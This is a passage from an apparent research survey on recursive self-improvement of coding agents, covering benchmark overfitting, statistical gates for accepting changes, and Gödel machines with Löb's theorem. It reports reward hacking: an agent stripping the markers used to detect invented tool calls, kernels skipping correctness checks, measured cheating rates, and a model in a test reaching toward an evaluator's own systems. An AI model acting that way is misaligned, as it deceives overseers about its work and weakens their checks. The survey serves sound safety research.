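*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about overfitting. In November 2026, the researchers reran both methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent Chinese model, searching on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. They then tested the resulting agents, unchanged, on two other benchmarks.

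| | SWE-bench Pro, used in the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

Averaged over three runs, both methods gained more than 25 points on the tasks they had searched on and almost nothing elsewhere. The final SWE-bench Pro score came from the same 60 tasks as the search, so it doesn't measure how the agents would do on other tasks from that benchmark.

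The results were less discouraging with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, although each method had only one run. Both agents gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained eight on Polyglot. Ren and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, ELITE, which uses no task scores during the search. But they gave all the methods the same starting agent and model, and the contrast in the table is too large to dismiss.

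The agents that transferred well in 2025 had started with the same basic scaffold, so a crude starting point can't fully explain the earlier success. Perhaps newer models handle crude tools better, leaving fewer improvements that help everywhere. The search would then find more changes that suit only the tasks used in the search.

### Learning more from each test

Most of these systems base each change on one failed attempt, and the cause of the failure may be peculiar to that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but lets the agent compare attempts. Sometimes the agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. It can also see how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the attempts suggests what to change. Both comparisons use logs the search has already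 produced, so they need no extra tests.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, the Mendel Gödel Machine's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on about 60 Polyglot tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both started at 68.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%.

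The agents developed on Polyglot were also tested on tasks from two other benchmarks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent got slightly worse on SWE-bench Pro and slightly better on the multilingual version, much as in the November rerun. Comparing attempts may therefore help an agent find changes that are useful beyond the benchmark it was developed on.

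The size of the advantage is uncertain because Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs. When they removed the comparison between lineages, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below the score of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Removing one useful feature should not normally be worse than removing both, so random variation between runs may amount to several points.

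### When testing is the bottleneck

Writing a change takes far fewer resources than finding out whether it helps. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) measured the resources used by each step in a search on Polyglot.

| Step | Cost | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Write one change | $0.12 | 0.19 hours |
| Ask a model to compare two agents | $0.04 | 0.004 hours |
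| Test one agent on 50 tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 hours |

A 50-task test takes as many resources as writing 50 changes. If the search has to wait for the test before making the next change, its speed depends mainly on how many tasks it can run at once. Infrastructure is therefore a limit, because even an agent with plenty of ideas needs isolated environments, processors and money to test them.

Their method, SIFT, reduces the waiting in two ways. It writes and tests changes at the same time, on separate machines, which accounted for most of the increase in speed. It also asks a model to read the code of two agents and predict which is better. The search combines these verdicts by giving each agent a strength θ, chosen to fit the formula

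chance that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

SIFT ranks agents with the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to rank players from match results. It compares each new agent with at most ten strong ones, which costs less than 50 cents per new agent. SIFT can then start building on a promising agent before that agent's test has finished.

With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on Polyglot, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, SIFT scored 29.8%, so the faster infrastructure alone roughly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the judge's advice added about five points. The judge was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so the agent had outside help and was not just judging itself.

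Fu and colleagues also tried Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The agent with the highest score during the search solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. But over three full tests it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred had solved only 18 tasks during the search but averaged 36.7% on the full tests. A faster search that selected agents by their 50-task score would therefore have chosen the weaker agent sooner. The judge had identified from the code that the top scorer's main new feature, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

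Testing has also become about a hundred times cheaper. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine spent about $5.80 on each SWE-bench task it attempted. Its rerun in November 2026 cost $45 for 810 attempts, or about 6 cents each, including the cost of writing the changes. The lower cost lets a search test more changes, but repeating the same 60 tasks can't show whether those changes work on different ones. The rerun's gains still did not transfer with the DeepSeek model.

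### Do later agents make better changes?

*Hyperagents* provides the best test of recursion. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for turning a failure log into a suggested improvement, and the agent could not change them. HyperAgents lets the agent edit these instructions too. It did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, but its main advantage was on other kinds of work.

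The researchers first let agents improve themselves at two unrelated jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the agents to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that proposes improvements (the improver) and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. This is close to the comparison needed to test for recursive self-improvement.

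| What moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 points |
| Only the improver | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The experienced improver was clearly better than the original. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new job, even though people had adapted that system to the two earlier jobs. Part of the 62-point gain was probably easy to get, because the starting grader scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. But the original improver usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds.

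Much of what the improvers had learned was how to keep records. They had built tools their developers had left out, including code to track scores across versions and a memory of what earlier changes had done. In one note, an improver recorded that a change meant to make a paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, and the reviewer had accepted 94% of papers.

Another experiment suggests that this advantage was mostly a head start. The researchers let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds on the grading job. Agents that began with experience reached 64% accuracy and agents that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Its agents also couldn't change how the main experiments selected parents or scored results. (In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another recent system, the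 evaluation criteria change during the search too.)

In several other experiments, the gains came early. When the first agent wrote every change for the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress soon tapered off. In a ten-round run of ELITE that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. The starting scaffolds were simple, so the first changes may have fixed obvious faults that would not recur. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave little room for gains, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has stopped improving or the test has become too easy.

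An agent can still improve when it starts with a better scaffold and a strong current model. ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by six to eight points on two benchmarks that ELITE had not used in its search. These results come from a single experiment.

### What the scaffold cannot change

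A better scaffold can bring out abilities the model already has and look up facts it lacks. But it can't change how well the model understands those facts or works out why an attempt failed. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own method, which shows an agent two attempts and helps only if the agent's model can explain the difference between them.

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's larger run, the new scaffold raised GPT-5 mini's score on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite from 44.0% to 49.0%. The search had used 93 of those tasks. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the full GPT-5 in the same scaffold raised the score to 57.3%, a gain of 8.3 points, compared with the 5 points gained from 8,000 task attempts spent improving the scaffold.

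By August 2026, the longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, an agent with a self-written scaffold, had operated for 161 days, made 1,085 changes to its own code and spent $110,600 on models. Other models reviewed its changes and had recently blocked 63.5% of its attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared a frozen version of Ouroboros with OpenAI's Codex, using the same model for both. On 655 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a statistical tie.

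Ouroboros therefore matched a leading commercial scaffold on that test but did not surpass it. The test used a finished version, so it doesn't show how much the self-made changes contributed. Ouroboros can also choose which company's model to use, so it may become more capable without writing a better scaffold. To improve the model itself, an agent would have to change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues expect that future versions of their system could rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left this out because of the computing power and complexity involved.

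## How can a test mistake a bad change for an improvement?

A change that makes an agent no better, or even worse, can raise its test score in two ways. The changed agent may exploit a weakness in the test (gaming), or it may score well by chance. Scores vary between runs and between sets of tasks, so a search that tries many changes and keeps those with high scores will keep some that were only lucky.

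These failures need different remedies. Adding test tasks reduces the effect of luck, because good and bad luck tend to average out, but it does nothing about a loophole that all the tasks share. For example, an agent that can delete failing tests will get a perfect score however many tasks there are.

### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of gaming when its developers gave it a goal other than solving coding tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside its agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using the tool when its context became very long. In one log, it reported that six database tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds to see whether agents could fix this by rewriting their own code.

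Each agent attempted three coding tasks and could score from 0 to 2 on each. It earned up to one point for a log without invented tool use. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in all its calls to Claude.

To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If Claude imitated a tool call in its own text, it would copy the markers too. Separate code searched Claude's text for these markers, which a real tool call would never put there.

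Agent 96 scored 1.67 honestly. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and later changes removed invented tool calls from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, because it had stopped writing the markers that the checking code looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the code could no longer detect them. A gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept agent 114 over agent 96.

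The change looked harmless. The new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but in a different format, and a comment in the code described the change as a switch to structured records. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it.

The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it, though they give no rates. Hiding the checking code did not prevent gaming, because it relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. Eurisko's rule H59 exploited a similar weakness by adding its name to the records that determined its score.

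### Speed-ups that skipped the check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Outside users soon found that some did not work. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

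Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing code, which sometimes let kernels skip the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Import AI (2025) compared this to a student marking their own homework.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes such an exploit, in which the kernel does nothing and so finishes almost immediately. The test then reads the kernel's output from memory that already contains the correct answer, and records a pass. In other cases, a model writes a genuine kernel but never calls it. Skipping the work is the fastest way to finish, so a search for speed will strongly favour these tricks once it finds them.

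### How often current models cheat

In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents game their tests. Gray Swan also does private work for AI laboratories but pays for these public tests itself. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with gaming |
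|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce gaming, but even the lowest rate matters in an improvement loop. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates and each has a 0.8% chance of gaming the test. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.992^100, or 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 98%. If gaming earns a high score, the search will select that candidate and build on it. Gray Swan's scenarios weren't improvement loops, so the rates in a real loop could be higher or lower. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

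The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to break the rules of some hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

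Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task it can complete would take a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

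Asking the model is not a reliable way to catch cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, was more encouraging. It found an explicit rationale in 72% of the gaming episodes, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch many cases but would miss those with no stated rationale.

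Held-out tests may not help much either. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. Adding held-out tests only slightly improved the detection of gaming. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. But the change that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers would have been a clear case only to a judge that knew what the markers did.

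### How luck gets selected

Even an agent that cannot game its test may pass by luck. With its new search tool, the coding agent discussed earlier fixed seven test bugs it had missed before, but failed on three it had fixed. Its results on the other 40 of the 50 bugs were the same, so only these ten are evidence of which version is better.

If the search tool made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance of at least seven heads in ten tosses is 176/1,024, so a useless tool would do this well about 17% of the time.

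In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify three sources of false promotion. One is picking the best of several candidates, because the best score in a batch is usually partly luck. If the agent had written eight useless tools and their results were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one won seven or more of its ten coin tosses.

Repeated testing can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a stricter gate gives each useless change only a 5% chance of passing. Over 50 rounds, with one useless change per round, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

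Statisticians have long had corrections for both problems, but these assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data. The third source of false promotion is an agent using test data to write its changes. If an agent reads in a log that it failed a task because of an unusual file name, it can write a rule for that name and then pass the same task, but that pass is no longer evidence about other tasks. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project went further and worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time.

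### What the proposer learns from the test

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overfitting directly in *VHarness-SRSI*. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the scaffold around a smaller model that answers questions about videos. The scaffold selected frames, called tools and controlled the model's reasoning. After each round, Claude saw how its scaffolds had done on the same validation questions. Lin and colleagues kept other questions for a final test.

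The researchers varied how much Claude could see. In the most restricted version, it saw which questions a scaffold had answered correctly and counts such as the number of frames used. In another, it also saw the text of the questions and a record of the scaffold's work. In the fullest version, it saw the video frames too. They ran each version nine times, using three sizes of validation set.

The validation score exceeded the held-out score by an average of 2.0 points with the least feedback and 3.2 points with the most. Scaffolds that people had written without seeing the validation questions had no such gap.

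The difference was only 1.2 points, but gains on the validation questions also carried over less to held-out questions as feedback increased. With the least feedback, a scaffold that scored one point higher on the validation questions scored 0.54 points higher on the held-out ones. With the most feedback, this fell to 0.30. Lin and colleagues attribute the change to fitting the validation questions, which accounted for 31% of the differences between validation scores with the least feedback and 56% with the most. The share due to random noise hardly changed.

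The version of the search with the least feedback produced scaffolds at least as accurate on held-out questions as those from the other versions. Restricting feedback may work less well for other kinds of work, because an agent that can't see why it failed may need many more attempts to find the cause, unless it has other tasks it can examine freely.

### A gate that returns only its decision

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, gives the proposer even less information from the test set. It works as follows:

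1. Before the search starts, draw n test tasks at random from the kind of work that matters, and keep them separate from the tasks used for development.
2. In each round, let the proposer write up to K candidates, using the development tasks and the gate's earlier decisions.
3. Run each candidate and the current agent on the same n test tasks. Count the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds and those on which only the current agent succeeds.
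4. Calculate the chance that a useless candidate would do at least this well, using the coin-toss calculation above. Statisticians call this a paired sign test.
5. Promote a candidate only if this chance is below a limit that depends on the history of the search. If several candidates pass, promote the one with the largest measured gain.
6. Tell the proposer which candidate won, if any, but give it no scores or task results.

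The last step makes the problem manageable. Suppose each round has one candidate, and the gate has promoted exactly one of the first two. It promoted either the first or the second, so only two histories are possible. The proposer receives no other information about the test tasks, so its next candidate depends only on which history occurred and on its own random choices, which could have been fixed in advance.

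Before drawing the test tasks, someone could therefore, in principle, list the candidates that would follow each possible history. The tasks would then be fresh data for every candidate on the list. This turns the problem of adapting to the test into the familiar problem of making many comparisons, and the gate can divide its allowance for error among those comparisons.

If there have been p promotions before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened, and K^p ways to choose the winners. REUSE sets the error allowance for each comparison in round t at

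δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where α is the acceptable chance of even one false promotion in the whole search. The first two factors in the denominator divide the allowance among rounds and numbers of promotions. C(t − 1, p) and K^p cover the possible histories, and the remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. Added over every comparison that could ever occur, the allowances come to no more than α.

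Returning scores to the proposer would make this approach unworkable. With one candidate per round, 49 rounds with five promotions have about 1.9 million possible decision histories. If the proposer also received each candidate's score out of 500, there could be about 10^132.

The gate splits δ between the sign test and an estimate of the least that the agent has probably improved. An auditor can read this estimate, but the proposer can't. With an even split, α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the limit for the sign test in round 1 is 0.6%, far below the search tool's result of 17%. To pass with ten differing results, the tool would have had to win all ten.

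### How large a gain must be

REUSE will usually miss a real improvement if it is too small. For a large test set, the smallest gain that it can reliably detect is approximately

smallest detectable gain = √(2dL / n), with L = ln(2 / δ)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. Take a test set of n = 500 tasks, d = 0.2, one candidate per round and α = 0.05.

| | Round 1 | Round 50, no promotions yet | Round 50, after five promotions |
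|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.0125 | 0.0000098 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| L | 5.1 | 12.2 | 29.7 |
| Smallest detectable gain | 6.4 points | 9.9 points | 15.4 points |

The allowance for error is about 50 billion times smaller in the last column than in the first, but the smallest detectable gain is only 2.4 times larger, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. The threshold is still demanding, since the gate would need about 5,000 tasks to detect a two-point gain in round 1 and about 30,000 in round 50 after five promotions.

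The rising threshold is a problem for self-improvement because gains often shrink as a search goes on. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of gates, the threshold must rise somewhat if a search can continue indefinitely on one test set. Fresh test tasks would help, but REUSE doesn't yet allow for them.

The formula also shows that a test can detect smaller gains from narrow changes, because their results vary less by chance. If a change affects the result on only 5% of tasks instead of 20%, the smallest detectable gain in round 1 falls from 6.4 points to 3.2. An agent that changes one tool at a time is therefore easier to check than one that rewrites its whole scaffold.

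Many of the searches described earlier used about 60 coding tasks. For 60 tasks and d = 0.2, the formula gives a threshold of 18 points, even in the first round. This is only a rough guide for such a small test set, but it shows that 60 tasks provide little evidence about a gain of two or three points.

### A test on forest data

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other gates on Covertype, a table of data on forest areas. The task was to predict whether each area had a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to an ordinary machine learning program, such as using different columns of the table or a different type of classifier.

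Each search lasted 200 rounds and reused either 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. The researchers ran each method 30 times with each test set size. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method could use.

They also included two gates with simpler statistical tests. One was based on PACE, which limits the chance of error in each decision but not over the whole search. The other split a 5% error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. The results below are for 2,000 test examples.

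| Gate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of each batch | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Evolutionary search favouring the best so far | 14.3 | 89 | 6.7 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Equal division of the allowance | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The evolutionary search had the highest rate of false promotions, at 20.7%, while REUSE had none with either test set size. REUSE did much better than the equal division, probably because it allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

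Keeping the best of each batch led to almost exactly the same final gain as REUSE, so its 75 false promotions did little lasting damage. But they did make the measured gain less accurate. The reused test set exaggerated it by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. Keeping the best of each batch is good enough for people who only want a better forest classifier. The choice between the two methods matters more when people need to know how much a system has improved, or when a bad change could do more harm than a small loss of accuracy.

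The experiment was also much easier than testing a coding agent. A classifier can process thousands of test examples with little compute, whereas each coding task may take an agent many steps. Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and model training for future work. They note that overfitting to shared benchmarks has often been milder in practice than the theoretical worst case. But some agents do overfit badly, as in the November 2026 reruns with DeepSeek, where large gains barely carried over to other benchmarks.

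### No false acceptances, or only a small share?

REUSE and the Statistical Gödel Machine are both designed to avoid even one false promotion, but they use different kinds of test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that requires fresh evidence for each candidate. The gate keeps the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the error allowance has been used in a protected layer that candidates can't change.

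One of their tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with £1 and bets a fraction λ of its money on the candidate at each task:

money after n tasks = (1 + λx₁) × (1 + λx₂) × … × (1 + λxₙ)

Here x is 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the current agent succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. If the candidate is no better, the money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore stop testing and accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of error. With λ = 0.5, the search tool's seven wins and three losses would turn £1 into only £2.14.

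PACE uses a test of this kind with the same error limit in every round. The Statistical Gödel Machine tightens the limit to keep the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change below 5%. Under one of its schedules, the limit for the tenth candidate is 0.05/110, so the money must reach £2,200.

TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*). This is looser than the standard of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which a run fails if it accepts 20 changes and one is harmful, even though the bad share is only 5%. As more changes pass, TRUST can allow more error in later tests. A language model also gives more of this error allowance to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model's guesses are poor.

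Which standard is better depends on what a bad change can do. Accepting a small share of bad changes to make faster progress is reasonable if they only make an agent slightly worse at answering questions and someone can undo them later. But even one bad change might be unacceptable if it could disable a safety check.

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on three question-answering and programming benchmarks with two language models. They ran 30 rounds five times for each of the six combinations of benchmark and model. The greedy gate accepts any candidate with a higher validation score. These are the averages across all six combinations.

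| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

TRUST therefore rejected about six out of every seven real improvements. It still finished slightly ahead of the greedy gate on average, though the greedy gate did better in two of the six combinations. The changes TRUST accepted were presumably large, and later bad changes undid little of their benefit. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes across all runs of both versions. Both versions used simpler tests than the betting test, which may partly explain why they accepted so few changes.

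The formal guarantee behind TRUST is weaker than its results. In these experiments, a change counted as bad only if the agent lost at least 10 points, and the guarantee limited the expected share of such changes to 30%. The guarantee also relies on a number for how much reusing validation tasks could inflate a score. Gao and colleagues set this number by hand and say they don't yet know how to find its exact value from data. REUSE doesn't need this number because it hides the scores.

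### The cost of rejecting real gains

Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly the chance of accepting a useful change falls as a test gets stricter. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations, a small but real improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test with a 5% error limit. Under the stricter limit for the tenth candidate, its chance was under 5%. They also calculated that no test with that stricter limit could raise the chance above 15% without more observations.

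The extra strictness was not always worth it. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly changed the settings of a program that calculates integrals. A quick test on eight examples accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and produced slightly better final settings, but it used nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% limit did just as well with fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In the simulations, almost all the errors that the stricter gate avoided involved accepting changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones.

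Even a strict gate easily accepts large improvements. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then continued training it at different learning rates. One candidate was 11.9 points more accurate over 25,000 comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but was no better in the new comparisons, so the gate rejected it. On another set of images, the rejected candidate's advantage was only 0.04 points.

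A loop without a statistical gate also rejects real improvements. The current version usually holds its place because it got the highest score so far, and that score is probably partly luck, so each new candidate has to beat a lucky score. Lin and colleagues estimate that this put candidates in the video experiments about one point behind from the start. Of the abandoned candidates tested on held-out questions, 37% were better than the version they had failed to replace.

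A single unlucky result could also affect the rest of a search. In two runs with the same settings, Claude tried giving the model more video frames. With this change, the model answered ten more validation questions correctly in one run and ten fewer in the other. In the second run, Claude's notes called the idea "MINED OUT", and that run's best scaffold never used more than 16 frames. Across 12 runs, the final scaffolds that used more frames averaged 67.6% on held-out questions, compared with 64.9% for those that stayed near 16.

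Lin and colleagues then changed the search so that it tested each part of the scaffold several times, regardless of the early results, and never showed Claude the validation questions. Across four benchmarks, the average held-out score was 6.2% higher than with the original search, and the gap between validation and held-out scores was 38% smaller.

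## Can a program prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A statistical gate can make false promotions rare but can't rule them out, because its verdict is based on only a sample of tasks. A mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making.

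### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the main work, such as controlling a robot, and can use any existing method. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. Usefulness means higher expected utility, typically the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. The searcher has to prove that

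utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the present code

Once it finds a proof, the machine hands control to the new code, which may replace anything, including the solver and the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the benefit of any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of reward, but the searcher would find another next week that adds 45 even after accounting for the delay. The inequality is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove it. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted change "globally optimal". He means that it is the best choice given the machine's utility function, axioms and search, which is a much weaker claim than that it produces the best program that could exist.

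The machine could even rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the new function was better by the standard of the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) gives a similar condition for agents in general. The ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current utility function.

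The proofs start from standard mathematics and probability, plus axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, the environment and the utility function. The hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the machine's memory. The environment axioms can be vaguer, perhaps specifying only that the world follows an unknown distribution from a set of probability distributions.

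### Why useful proofs are hard to get

Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries proof-writing programs in a fixed order that favours short ones, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. If a 100-bit program would find the proof, the search takes roughly 2^100, or 10^30, times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls this search asymptotically optimal because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, but no computer could run for that long. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it must first prove that the speed-up is useful.

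AI systems now find difficult proofs far faster than this blind search would, so deciding what to prove is a more basic obstacle. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The proof only has to show whether the machine's utility is higher with the change or without it, and doesn't have to calculate either value.

For the coding agent that wrote itself a search tool, by contrast, a proof would have to show that the tool leads to more fixed bugs for as long as the agent is in use. That depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool, and on which bugs people will bring to it. Nobody has axioms from which either can be derived. Training produces weights that do well on examples, but no logical argument for why they do well.

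*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that "logical certainty is an illusion" for such agents. In the book's view, a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it depends on assumed probabilities and on the agent's memory being reliable. This is a fair objection to proofs about future rewards, but it is weaker against a proof that two pieces of code give the same output, which assumes little about the world beyond working hardware.

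### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that relies on proofs also has difficulty approving a successor that relies on them. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't predict every action of the faster agent, but it knows that each one will come with a proof in T. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove this sentence for any action b:

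if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a formal system T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true," T can already prove the statement itself. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can establish its own reliability only on statements it can already prove. If an agent using T could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, it could also prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones.

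Let φ stand for "b is safe". Löb's argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

1. If T proves S, it also proves "if T proves S, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves S, it can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves S".
3. Together these give a proof of φ. So if T proves S, T proves φ, and T can establish this fact about itself.
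4. Now suppose T can also prove "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 3, this gives "if T proves S, then φ". That is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. By step 3, T therefore proves φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An agent can often vouch for a successor with a weaker proof system. But that successor can vouch only for one that is weaker still, so the line of agents gradually loses the ability to prove useful things.

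Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all later rewrites, since their effects count towards utility. That is true of any proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem makes some proofs hard to find. The machine can still approve a subroutine that returns the same results faster, because it can do so without showing that everything it proves is true. It has more trouble when the benefit of a rewrite depends on whether everything the new version proves will be true.

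### Ways round the obstacle

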